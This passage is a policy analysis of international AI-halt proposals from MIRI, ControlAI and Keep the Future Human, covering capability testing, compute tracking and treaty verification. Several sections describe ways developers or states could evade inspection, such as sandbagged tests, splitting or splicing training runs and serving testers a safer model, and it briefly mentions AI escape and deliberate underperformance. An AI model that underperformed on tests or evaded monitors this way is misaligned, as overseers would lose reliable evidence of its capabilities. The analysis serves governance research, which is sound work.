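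Article X has a very different rule for the two main powers, the United States and China. The CTB must give them "all information it receives or generates" to support their own verification, and may not filter or withhold anything. Test scores are information the CTB generates, so both countries would receive every result in full, while France might get only a summary of the tests on a French company's model.

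The two articles are compatible if Article XIII applies to everyone except the two powers. That is probably the most sensible reading, but Article XIII does not state this exception. A company could also argue that Article X does not cover its test results because they are used to set limits, not to check compliance.

Checkpoints are a harder case, because a checkpoint contains the model's parameters, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Read literally, Article X would require the CTB to give the American checkpoints it receives to China and the Chinese ones to the United States, which Article XIII forbids. Scher and colleagues can hardly have intended this, since they also bar inspectors from carrying data out of a training facility. Companies would still want the agreement to rule it out explicitly before they handed over their most valuable files. One sentence could do this by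 giving Article XIII priority for parameters and Article X priority for results.

### American and Chinese verification

American and Chinese intelligence agencies would verify compliance alongside the CTB, partly through satellites and other remote surveillance. In Article X, all parties promise not to interfere with one another's surveillance or hide things from it. To check that the research bans are being followed, the two countries could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

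The Council must agree by consensus to any short-notice inspection, which the draft calls a challenge inspection, so either power can block one on its own territory. If the Council agrees, the country must open the site within 24 hours. A country can face up to twenty such inspections a year. A government that cannot get an inspection can still use its own satellites and informants.

It has no equivalent for capability evaluations. American inspectors can read a Chinese company's code and count its chips, but if the CTB concludes that the finished model is harmless, they cannot run their own tests without the owner's permission. They would have the CTB's results, assuming that Article X prevails, but the CTB would have chosen the tests and decided how much effort to put into eliciting the model's capabilities. Results depend heavily on elicitation, so American officials might reasonably want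 to try other prompts or tools. Both governments could send observers to the tests and propose additional ones, which would give them much of what they need without letting them copy the model.

Verification in MIRI's plan otherwise relies on hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compare the enforcement measures in eight proposals. By their count, MIRI's November draft includes 11 of 15 measures to prevent cheating at monitored facilities, among them cameras, inspectors and limits on how fast chips can exchange data. Capability testing is not among the 15, but this is weak evidence about its importance because their paper covers only hardware.

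### How the versions differ

The article on testing barely changed between the two drafts. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the September 2025 version, the International Superintelligence Agency has the CTB's role, and Article XIII is otherwise almost word for word the same. The power to pause a run over worrying capabilities is there too. MIRI rewrote much of what surrounds these clauses:

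| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of a declared run | The agency; 30 days' silence counts as consent, unless it asks for more time | American and Chinese inspectors, in writing |
| List of permitted techniques | None | Whitelist |
| Information about declared runs | Secret, unless the agency finds a violation | The CTB shares it with the United States and China |
| Keeping an emergency change after 30 days | Majority vote of the Council | Consensus of the Council |
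| Exceptions to the limits | Two-thirds vote of the Council | The CTB decides, but either power can veto |

The contradiction over test results probably comes from this revision. The September draft required secrecy for both declared runs and tests, so Article XIII was consistent with the articles around it. In the November draft, MIRI gave the United States and China access to everything but left Article XIII unchanged.

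Under the September draft, the consequences of the same test would also have been harder to overturn. A majority of the fifteen-member Council could have kept the tighter limits in the French example. If only the required ten members had attended and all had voted, six votes would have been enough, even with the United States and China both opposed. No single country could have cancelled a pause. But the September draft made approval easier, because a training run could have gone ahead if the agency did not reply. The November draft is therefore stricter before training starts but weaker once a test has found a problem.

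MIRI's May 2026 summary gives testing the same role, describing Article XIII as a way to update the training limits in Article IV. Article XIII itself also mentions chip clusters, monitoring of chip use and restricted research. The summary says detailed results are secret by default but omits the CTB's duty to share everything with the United States and China. A diplomat who read the summary alone would probably conclude that even those two countries receive only summaries of the results.

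Scher and colleagues published a conference version of the agreement on 15 July 2026. It contains the main argument and refers readers to the full paper for the articles, so it does not change the CTB's powers. It explains the approval of training runs, the whitelist and the tracking of chips, but does not mention that the CTB could test a model.

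## Testing in A Narrow Path and Keep the Future Human

MIRI's drafts would ban most large training runs, so testers would have fairly small models to examine. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would let companies train much larger models under supervision. Both plans give national authorities most of the work of judging whether each of these models is too capable.

### A regulator with three licences

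In Phase 0 of *A Narrow Path*, national AI regulators would have "adequate independence from political decision-making". They could stop a training run or an entire project, revoke licences permanently and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases they could dissolve a company and auction its assets.

ControlAI also promotes a version of this regulator that one country could set up alone. Its undated brief for lawmakers, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, proposes turning existing AI safety institutes into independent regulators with legal powers. The British version places the regulator under the science and technology ministry, and the American version adds assessing threats and trends to the regulator's duties. The brief proposes three licences.

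Developers would need a licence to train models above 10²⁵ FLOP, so DeepSeek-R1, at an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would not need one. MIRI's November draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Applicants would submit plans for reducing the risks, including how they would shut down a system that proved unacceptably dangerous. Because the model would not exist yet, the regulator would have to judge these plans and what it knows about the developer's earlier models.

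Data centres and cloud providers would need a compute licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the speed of about 100 H100s. They would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. A data centre just under the licensing threshold would need more than three years at full speed to reach the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, so a developer who wants to finish sooner has to use a licensed site or spread the run over several unlicensed ones.

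An application licence covers developers who build on a licensed model, and it can't work without capability testing. Approval is automatic if the new product brings no significant improvement in capability. A company that puts a licensed model into a tax-advice website would presumably be approved automatically. If another company gave the same model a programming environment, long-term memory and permission to work overnight, somebody would have to test the model with and without these additions to measure how much they help. ControlAI does not state whether the regulator or the applicant would do this. Still, unlike MIRI's training limits, the rule covers cases where new tools make an old model more powerful.

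### Compute thresholds and capability limits

The licences set no maximum size. The upper limit comes from four prohibitions, which correspond to the safety conditions in *A Narrow Path* and also apply to models below the thresholds. If a developer breaks one, the regulator can revoke its licences, delete its AI systems and pursue criminal charges. The regulator therefore uses computation to identify which companies to watch, and judges whether a model is legal by its capabilities. MIRI's November draft instead bases legality on size, and the authority uses test results mainly to help set the size limit.

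The standard of proof varies between the prohibitions in A Narrow Path. An AI must not be able to escape its environment, so one successful escape in a test would prove a violation. For the rule on "unbounded" AIs, the burden of proof is on the developer. A Narrow Path defines these as systems without a safety case, which is a robust argument that the AI won't use the capabilities of concern. A model that passed the regulator's tests would still be illegal if nobody could explain why it was safe. But the rule could still allow a model with a dangerous ability, as long as the developer can argue convincingly that the model won't use it. That would be a claim about the model's behaviour, which a capability evaluation doesn't measure.

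The ban on systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks is the hardest to apply. *A Narrow Path* mentions "general intelligence benchmarks" without naming any. An AI Safety Board, advised by a Scientific Advisory Group, would define the thresholds and the relevant capabilities. The Board could give a model and a group of human experts the same thousand tasks, but it would have to decide which tasks count as general and whether the ban covers a model that beats the experts on most of them, say 700, or only one that beats them on all.

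Timing is also a problem, because a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes less than twelve days on 10,000 H100s at full speed. ControlAI wants licensing to keep models safe before, during and after development, which suggests testing checkpoints, but the brief has no schedule for these tests.

The Board would also have to lower the thresholds as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, the training threshold would have to fall to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year to cover the same abilities, and models the size of DeepSeek-R1 would then need a licence. After two years it would be close to 10²⁴, where MIRI's ban begins. To keep the three-year margin, the threshold for the compute licence would also have to fall over those two years, from about 100 H100s to 11, and university departments would then need licences.

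ControlAI gives the Board the power to order the shutdown of a model or an application. In an emergency, Miotti and colleagues would have the compute provider or the developer carry out the shutdown. One reader objected that these companies might hesitate because of the cost, and suggested letting the regulator shut systems down directly and letting companies sue if it acted needlessly. That seems better for a fast-moving emergency, but regulators don't yet have the control over hardware it would require.

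Phase 1 adds international bodies: a safety commission, a joint research organisation called GUARD, and a tribunal. GUARD would do advanced research for its members while restrictions on competitors stayed in force, so some of the most powerful models might come from an organisation that the governments own together. A national regulator that finds a dangerous ability in a company's model can delete the model. An international commission would find it harder to recommend deleting a model from a project in which its own member states had invested.

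### Attempts to break A Narrow Path

In June 2025 Apart Research, which runs short research contests on AI safety, held one to find ways *A Narrow Path* could fail. Gideon Daniel Giftson T reviewed all six of its policies and found vague definitions, an unfair licensing system and no planning for rare, extreme events, according to Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research*. He also judged the policies on AI capabilities technically unsound, which is his most serious criticism because the plan relies on capability limits.

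As remedies, he proposed oversight starting at chip manufacture and a moratorium on general AI systems until the tools for analysing them catch up. He admitted that even these would not guarantee twenty years without superintelligence. A reviewer praised the entry for raising sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test) and for noticing how little reason states have to join in Phase 0.

Another participant examined how the plan would work in China and described four ways in which it could fail there:

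- **A captured regulator.** An agency that begins by following the treaty gives in to pressure from officials and companies. It underreports one training run, then accepts a sandbagged test, until a laboratory approaches superintelligence with the regulator either unaware or complicit.
- **A protected local company.** A laboratory becomes a source of growth and prestige for its region, and local officials help it shape safety assessments and delay inspections. The participant's precedent is the air-pollution plan of 2013 to 2017. Officials in Hebei and Shandong underreported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspectors.
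- **A divided model.** A laboratory trains several parts of a model on local and grey-market chips, with each part below the licensing threshold. It passes a basic audit, merges the parts into a much more capable system and deploys it.
- **A change of national interest.** China complies while it depends on foreign chips, then loses much of its reason to comply once it can make its own.

The divided model is the most speculative case because it assumes that merging separately trained parts would greatly increase ability. The other cases require no technical trick. In the first two, the test results are false because of who controls the testing. A foreign government would see the regulator's certificate but could not tell whether the test was honest. The participant warned that the risk isn't limited to China and that the United States and its leading laboratories may currently be the larger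 obstacle to AI governance.

The proposed remedy was to give up on independent regulators where the political system cannot support them and aim instead for competence, transparency and outside supervision. China's civil nuclear industry already works roughly like this. Its regulators sit inside ministries led by the Communist Party, but the International Atomic Energy Agency also carries out inspections. Under a halt, foreign or international testers would work alongside the national ones. *A Narrow Path* would need this arrangement from the first day of Phase 0.

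After A Narrow Path was published, a reader argued that its ban on AIs improving AIs would address few additional dangers and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. Its authors replied that limiting the ban to "found systems" had made it significantly less burdensome, though a follow-up comment suggested it would still be fairly onerous. The exchange did not deal with false test results. Another reader thought the plan's main weakness was that monitoring large data centres does little to stop algorithms from improving, and that better algorithms can make smaller models dangerous without anyone needing a licence.

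### Caps and accounting in Keep the Future Human

Aguirre separates AI that governments must prohibit from AI that they must manage. He would prohibit superintelligence, under rules clear enough for inspectors to verify. Less capable general-purpose systems involve many grey areas and need strong institutions to manage them. He would therefore enforce the outer limit by measuring computation and let those institutions judge the capabilities of systems below it.

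Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* caps the total computation used to produce any AI output at 10²⁷ FLOP, and the speed of any system at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the combined speed of about 100,000 H100s. The first cap is a thousand times MIRI's cap on training, partly because the two proposals have different purposes. Aguirre wants to stop a runaway to superintelligence, and he accepts that the cap "might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems".

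Operators would have to report any model above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At first they could submit good-faith quarterly estimates. Later, each output would carry a cryptographic record of the computation that produced it.

Keep the Future Human uses an unusually strict method of counting compute. Its *Appendixes* define a "compute causal graph", which includes every computation whose result could have changed a given output. Suppose a company trains a large model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, has it write practice material, and trains a small model on that material with 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Aguirre's method, the small model's total is at least 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because the large model contributed to it. Further training of an old model is also added to the original total. This method would close the gap in MIRI's draft that might let a developer split one run into several small ones, and it would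 count all the parts of the divided model in the Chinese scenario.

The same definition appears to limit how long an AI can work alone. If an agent's later outputs depend on its earlier ones, their computation adds up until a person significantly changes the input. An agent whose model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, running at the maximum speed, would reach the cap after 58 days. At a hundredth of that speed it could run for almost sixteen years, so the limit matters only for very large systems. Aguirre doesn't draw this conclusion, but the limit would give inspectors a way to restrict the most powerful autonomous systems without measuring autonomy.

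A more generous exemption leaves out the computation used for trial models that people discard on their own judgement. A company could train five models with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP each, keep the best and report only 5 × 10²⁶. This is reasonable if the count is meant to measure what went into the final model, but it understates how much computation the company used to find a good method.

Much of the enforcement would happen through chips. A remote authority, which Aguirre calls a governor, could allow a cluster only a certain amount of computation before it needed permission again, and could switch a model off by withholding that permission. The governor would receive information about the hardware's activity, and Keep the Future Human would allow oversight to be limited to that information, "with no direct access to data or models themselves". Companies would find this easier to accept, but an authority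 with no access to the model can't test it.

In the implementation appendix of Keep the Future Human, the US government first asks companies to stop any new run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP and tells other countries that it may lift the pause if they don't follow. Within about a year, it requires all runs above 10²⁵ FLOP to be registered and adds controls to the chips. The United States and China, with any other country that manufactures advanced chips, then negotiate an agreement and create an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency receives reports directly from the hardware. It can lower the cap to make up for better algorithms, or raise it if safety guarantees become strong enough.

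To decide how far to lower the cap, the agency would need to know what new models can do with a given amount of computation. Aguirre does not propose a testing laboratory for the agency, so it would have to rely on published results or on the national authorities that handle the lower tiers. But he suggests that international agencies might one day review safety cases.

### Who decides a system's tier

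Aguirre thinks the caps would probably not prevent AGI capable of serious harm unless they were quite low. Below them he therefore sorts systems by the three properties in his definition of AGI:

| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
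| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case with guarantees |
| RT-4 | Above either cap | Ban | Ban |

A system's tier between RT-0 and RT-3 depends on what counts as "strong". Keep the Future Human describes strong intelligence as human expert level at the tasks a model does best, and general models must reach that level across a broad range of tasks. GPT-4 is strong only in generality, so it would be in RT-1. MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play chess, Go and video games, is strong in both generality and intelligence, so it would be at least in RT-2. MuZero's developer would therefore need red-teaming and government approval to release it, while GPT-4's developer might need neither. Few people would consider MuZero the more dangerous of the two, which suggests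 that the categories need work before legal obligations are based on them.

The autonomy test is better designed because it covers what a system "can easily be made to perform", including with added tools. But easy modifications improve quickly. A model in RT-2 in January could reach RT-3 in June because somebody published a better program for running it, and the tier table doesn't require anyone to test it again.

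RT-3 is labeled "AGI" but applies at roughly expert level, which is below the "top human" standard in Aguirre's own definition of AGI. A coding agent that works for hours without supervision and matches professionals in many fields might already qualify for RT-3 without meeting that definition. The lower standard is safer for a regulator because it takes effect earlier.

Under RT-3, a company could legally build AGI if the national authority approved its safety and security plan in advance. To release the model, it would have to show that the system was controllable, aligned with human values and resistant to misuse, and had an off switch that nobody could remove. In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Aguirre defines a guarantee as a numerical probability of an event together with a reason to believe it. He hopes that mathematical proofs will eventually supply such reasons,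 but so far they work only for quite short programs and simple properties. The requirements would therefore amount to a prohibition for now. His later essay, "Control Inversion", argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of giving it to their makers, so he has presumably not become more optimistic about control.

National authorities make the formal decisions, registering RT-2 models and approving the safety and security plans for RT-3. Before an RT-2 model is released, authorities in every country where people could use it must approve its safety case and audits. The audits include black-box testing, in which testers see only the model's answers, and white-box testing, in which they can also examine its inner workings. The developer writes the safety case, so much of the evidence would come from the company seeking approval.

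A developer has to know a model's tier before training, because RT-3 needs prior approval and RT-2 needs only registration, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities that early. A company that honestly expected RT-2 might end up with an unapproved RT-3 model, and a dishonest one could claim to have expected RT-2. In an endnote, Aguirre calls judging systems only after building them "a dangerous road", because developers will face enormous pressure to use what they have paid for. The hard caps avoid the problem because developers can estimate FLOP in advance, but they don't help with models trained on less than 10²⁷ FLOP. One solution would be to make developers apply for the higher tier whenever they can't rule it out.

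### Liability for those who misjudge

Regulation would take years, so Aguirre wants legislators to change liability law first. If an autonomous agent disabled a hospital's computers, ordinary fault-based rules would require the hospital to prove that somebody was careless. For systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable, Aguirre proposes strict liability, under which the hospital would only have to prove that the agent caused the damage. Liability would also be joint and several, so the hospital could recover the full amount from any one of the responsible companies. Executives and board members could be personally liable for gross negligence and face criminal charges in the worst cases. A judge could order a company to stop training or running a system that endangered the public.

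Exemptions would return developers to the ordinary rules for systems that are small, weak, narrow, passive, or demonstrably safe and controllable. For all but small systems, the developer would have to submit a safety case to an agency or an agency-accredited auditor. The same company could need a government's approval to release a model but only a private auditor's approval to limit its liability. If companies can choose their auditor, they will have a reason to look for a lenient one.

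The exemption for weak systems has a loophole. Keep the Future Human describes weak AI as roughly below human expert level "at the tasks for which it is intended", so a model marketed as a mediocre customer-service assistant could qualify even if it was excellent at breaking into computers. The test for passive systems is better because they must remain unable to act independently even after modest modification. Aguirre could similarly judge weakness by what a system does well after a serious attempt to bring out its abilities.

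A small system needs no judgement about capability if its developer submits credible estimates showing that its training computation and maximum running speed are both at least ten times below the caps. A model trained with just under 10²⁶ FLOP, about 25 times the estimate for DeepSeek-R1, could therefore be exempt. If efficiency triples each year, then after two years a model of that size would match one that originally took 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is almost the cap. Unless somebody keeps lowering the threshold, the exemption will protect the developers of nearly the most capable systems that the plan was written to allow.

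Strict liability would still give companies a reason to run their own tests early, because they would have to pay for harm from dangers they missed. It would do little to prevent human extinction, because no court would be left to award damages. Aguirre accepts that liability is not the right mechanism for large-scale risks and wants regulation to take over, with companies earning an exemption from strict liability by complying.

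Keep the Future Human also acknowledges that its caps on computation may need to change. Faster hardware will bring smaller and smaller clusters under the rules, and better algorithms may require lower limits. Better algorithms might even make computation "largely irrelevant", in which case governments would need rules based on risk or capability instead. They would then have to use the tests in the lower tiers to enforce the outer limit as well, which would require a much more precise definition of "strong" than the proposal has now.

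The table compares the two plans as they stand. A positive result is one in which testers find an ability that the rules restrict.

| | *A Narrow Path* and ControlAI's brief | *Keep the Future Human* |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Mainly the national regulator, with safety cases from developers | Developers and independent auditors, with approval from national authorities |
| When | Before, during and after development, and when an application may add capability | Mainly before deployment, though developers must predict the tier before training |
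| What they test | Escape, improvement of other AIs, superhuman general ability | Autonomy, generality and intelligence |
| What follows a positive result | Loss of licences, deletion, shutdown or prosecution | A higher tier, strict liability and possibly a court order to stop |

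## Compute accounting and capability tests as triggers

A regulator under *A Narrow Path* could delete a model because of what it can do, while MIRI's November draft lets the authority act mainly on how much computation a training run uses. Either can be a trigger, an observable fact that, once established, requires or permits an authority to act. A halt needs triggers that appear before the danger does, that rival governments can check for themselves, and that still indicate roughly the same danger after years of technical progress. Neither computation nor capability meets all three requirements well.

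### Following the chips

Compute accounting starts at the factory, because very few companies can make AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and two or three firms dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Under Article VI of their draft, the Coalition Technical Body (CTB) tracks each new AI chip from fabrication until it reaches a declared data centre. A factory the CTB cannot monitor must stop making AI chips.

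Existing chips are harder to follow. Under Article V, each country sends the CTB a register of every cluster larger than sixteen H100s, with the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips. It updates the register at least every 90 days, announces any transfer two weeks ahead and waits for approval. A broken chip counts as a working one until the CTB certifies its destruction, so an owner can't write off chips as scrap and move them to a secret site.

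Some chips will be missing from the register. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000. Running at half speed, 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit above which runs are banned, in just over three weeks.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the most detailed account of the remaining steps. Their paper, written mostly at the research organisation RAND, draws on 18 expert interviews and had not gone through peer review. They argue that inspectors need confidence in four claims:

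- Nobody has a large undeclared cluster.
- Nobody is using a declared data centre for large undeclared work.
- Operators have described their declared work accurately.
- The declared models, data and code comply with the rules.

A cheat has to defeat only one of these checks, so the system is about as strong as the weakest one. Capability evaluations help with the last claim. Even perfect tests would miss a dangerous model in an undeclared data centre, so testing needs compute accounting to supply a complete list of models.

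### Checking what the chips did

Under the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, operators declare their models, data and code. Software examines this material on computers that both sides guard, and only a little information can leave those computers, such as a finding that the operator complied.

Inspectors then repeat part of the declared work. A developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training. The inspectors pick two neighbouring copies at random, redo the training between them and compare their result with the later copy. Small random differences between chips make exact matches unlikely, so the inspectors have to decide how much deviation to accept. If a developer has faked a tenth of the record, twenty random re-runs would have an 88 per cent chance of exposing it.

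Random re-runs are much less likely to catch a developer who joins the records of two genuine runs to make them look like one. If the join falls in one interval out of a thousand, twenty re-runs have about a 2 per cent chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend testing every interval with methods that need little compute, such as a search for sudden jumps in the model's parameters. A developer could also submit "training" code that merely copies in parameters calculated elsewhere. Random ordering of the training data makes such tricks harder, but it doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, which is common in post-training.

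Inspectors can re-run samples to show that the declared work took place. To check that the chips did nothing else, they compare the declared work with what the chips could have done. For example, a data centre with 20,000 H100s running at full speed could perform 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in thirty days. If its operator declares 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for answering customers' questions, the inspectors have to estimate how much of the full speed this kind of work allows, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they assume 40 per cent, the declared work accounts for only 73 per cent of what the chips could have done, and the remaining capacity, about 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is enough for five illegal training runs. If they assume 30 per cent, the declared work accounts for nearly all of the capacity.

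The right assumption is hard to establish. Baker and colleagues report that programs achieve anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of a chip's maximum speed. They suggest narrowing the estimate by measuring power use and checking whether its pattern fits the declared work. The most precise version might need a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. Baker and colleagues still expect sizeable errors, and they recommend the method for cases where a small share of undeclared work would do little harm.

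MIRI's limits leave little room for such errors. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a 5 per cent error could hide 5,000 chips, which would reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under five days at half speed. Baker and colleagues also had larger violations in mind, those that occupy thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running at half speed for two months perform about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times MIRI's limit, so their methods might miss a run that only slightly exceeds it.

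As a fallback, Article VII of Scher and colleagues' proposal requires operators to switch off any group of chips whose activity the CTB can't confirm, and inspectors check that the chips stay off. The CTB could also slow the connections between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than inference does. These measures could work early on, whereas the technical monitoring that Baker and colleagues describe will probably be easy to evade until researchers solve several open problems. In the meantime, governments would get some assurance from whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. But switching off a large data centre would cost its owner and customers a great deal, so governments would face pressure to accept weaker evidence.

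### When each trigger appears and who can check it

The main argument for using computation as a trigger is that an authority can refuse a declared training run before it starts. A capability limit has to wait for tests, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities. Refusing the run also means there is no dangerous model to steal and no investment that its owner is eager to recover.

The two triggers also require different access. An American inspector in Shenzhen can count chips and read a power meter without seeing a Chinese company's model. Testing requires the model itself, or at least a way to send it questions. Anyone can question a model that a company sells to the public, but Baker and colleagues point out that this doesn't cover models that a government or company uses in private, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the testers and give them answers from a safer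 model. Testers would need proof that the model they examined is the one in use, and re-running samples of the declared work is one way to get it.

| | Computation used in training | Capability found in a test |
|---|---|---|
| When an authority can establish it | Before training, from a declaration, or during it, from measurements and re-runs | After part of the training |
| Who can check it | Inspectors with access to chips and records, helped by satellites and informants | Testers with access to the model |
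| Typical error | Stops harmless large models and misses dangerous small ones | Misses abilities that the testers fail to bring out |
| What makes it out of date | Better algorithms, which get more ability from the same computation | Better prompts and tools, which improve a model after its test |

Unlike a computation limit, a capability limit does not have to change every time developers learn to do more with less computation. A ban on models that can break out of a secure network, for example, applies however little computation such a model needs. But a test result applies only to the model and tools that the testers had, so they would need to repeat the test whenever somebody found a better way to use an old model.

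### The dispute over compute thresholds

Researchers debated compute thresholds in 2024, mostly as a tool for ordinary regulation. In February, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* called compute a good lever for governments that want to regulate the inputs to AI, but warned that progress in hardware and software would make this method less effective. Sara Hooker was much more critical in July, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

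In *Training Compute Thresholds* (last updated August 2024), Heim and Koessler accepted that compute thresholds are imperfect and insufficient on their own. But they thought it "misguided" to debate whether capability thresholds are better, because regulators can use both. They wrote that capability thresholds might play a larger role in future, but that compute thresholds would probably remain useful.

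Their defence is strongest where crossing a threshold leads only to closer scrutiny. A company whose harmless model exceeds the threshold has to write reports and submit to tests. Under MIRI's draft, the company could not train that model at all without an exception, so the same imprecision does more harm. Hooker's objection also applies to a halt, but in a different form. A halt would prevent some of the change she worries about by forbidding the research behind it, but only if the ban on research works.

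Later work has made her objection more specific. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes several ways to get more ability from a small training run. Developers can use more computation when they run the model, train a small model on the answers of a larger one (distillation), or fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used in pre-training. For a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to pre-train, 1 per cent is 10²³, which is MIRI's limit for the further training of old models. Most ordinary fine-tuning of such a model would therefore stay below the limit, though the larger of these jobs would need approval.

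Fixed thresholds also cover more and more models if development continues. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10²⁶. ControlAI proposes a 10²⁵ threshold for its training licence, so its national regulators could have to examine a very large number of models. MIRI's ban avoids this problem by stopping growth in the number of models.

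### How quickly the limits go out of date

MIRI's draft requires no report for training runs up to 10²² FLOP and bans those above 10²⁴. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor *r* each year, they would make up this hundredfold difference in log 100 ÷ log *r* years. A developer could then train a model as capable as the largest the agreement originally allowed without reporting it.

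Estimates of *r* differ widely. Scher and colleagues use a factor of three, from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024). In December 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, put it at about six, and an analysis from MIRI suggested a range from 16 to 60.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Source | Time until the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 4.2 years |
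| 6-fold | Epoch AI | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI, low estimate | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, high estimate | 1.1 years |

These figures do not all measure the same thing. Ho and colleagues studied pre-training, while MIRI's range includes post-training and describes how little compute developers need to match existing abilities. Catching up is probably easier than advancing, partly because of distillation. It could remain easier during a halt, because people could still use the strongest existing models to train new ones. The CTB could keep distillation off its list of approved techniques, but that list applies only to runs above 10²² FLOP.

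At the highest rate, the required computation would fall by a factor of 2.7 in the 90 days between updates of the chip register, so the ordinary procedure for changing the limits would be much too slow.

Scher and colleagues want to stop the drift by restricting the research that causes it. Article VIII covers better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods of spreading training over many small sites to avoid monitoring, and the design of better AI chips. The CTB would classify this research as either controlled, meaning it may continue under supervision, or banned. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, so they think governments could track a significant share of the top researchers through interviews and employment records.

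The ban would have to be very effective. For the hundredfold gap to last twenty years, the period *A Narrow Path* envisages, efficiency could improve by no more than about 26 per cent a year. One advance as large as the transformer, which improved efficiency about sevenfold, would use up more than eight years of that allowance. Scher and colleagues concede that a small secret effort, such as work on a new kind of AI, might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Inspectors are less likely to notice such an effort than a hidden data centre.

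The other remedy is to lower the limits, which works until the permitted clusters become too small to find. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could indefinitely stop people from using a specified amount of computation or reaching a specified capability. They see verification mainly as a way to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. Rules on chip manufacture and large algorithmic experiments could provide more time. MIRI's authors think that defences will not be enough against superintelligence, so the halt has to hold until alignment research succeeds. If algorithmic research proves hard to police, the agreement could run out of enforceable limits before then.

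Heim and Koessler recommend more study of effective compute, a measure that adjusts the FLOP count for better algorithms. If efficiency tripled each year, a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP two years from now would count as 4.5 × 10²⁴ effective FLOP and break a limit of 10²⁴. Such a limit would tighten automatically as algorithms improved, but the authority would have to measure the improvement, most directly by testing new models against old ones. Governments that choose computation as their trigger would therefore still need capability tests.

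### Running a model instead of training it

The limits on training barely restrict inference, although developers can often make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer. It might write a thousand solutions to a problem and choose the best, or work through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model trained below a threshold could match models above it this way. The paper describes a case in which performance kept improving as inference grew by a factor of 10,000. The gains depend on the model and on good methods for using the extra computation, so giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times more might waste most of it.

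A threshold that included inference would be awkward to apply because its effect would depend on how somebody used the model as well as on the model itself. A legal file could become illegal if its use changed. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* considers adding a second, smaller threshold for some systems, but still describes inference as a big challenge for the whole approach.

MIRI judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously able to advance superintelligence. Companies have since reported that models do a substantial share of their research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI said the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher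 a few days, while people still set the priorities.

These are the companies' own measurements, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the OpenAI agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Independent measurement is also difficult. METR, a nonprofit that estimates the length of tasks AI can complete, warned in May 2026 that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

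The evidence does not show that AI can run a research programme alone. But MIRI's 2025 judgement is no longer a safe basis for leaving inference without controls, because a model that does a quarter of the work under supervision could speed up a forbidden project considerably. Scher and colleagues expected controls on inference to become necessary at that point, and to be more invasive than those on training.

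Compute accounting can't solve this problem by itself. The operator of the data centre in Texas could use a third of its 20,000 chips to run research agents based on a permitted model. Its compute accounts would still be accurate, because it did use the declared model for inference. Inspectors could detect the research only by examining what people had asked the model to do. Baker and colleagues would let inspectors examine samples of questions and answers on protected computers, but the samples would contain customers' private data and the purpose of a task is often unclear. For example, a faster program for multiplying large tables of numbers would help both a weather forecaster and someone training an AI.

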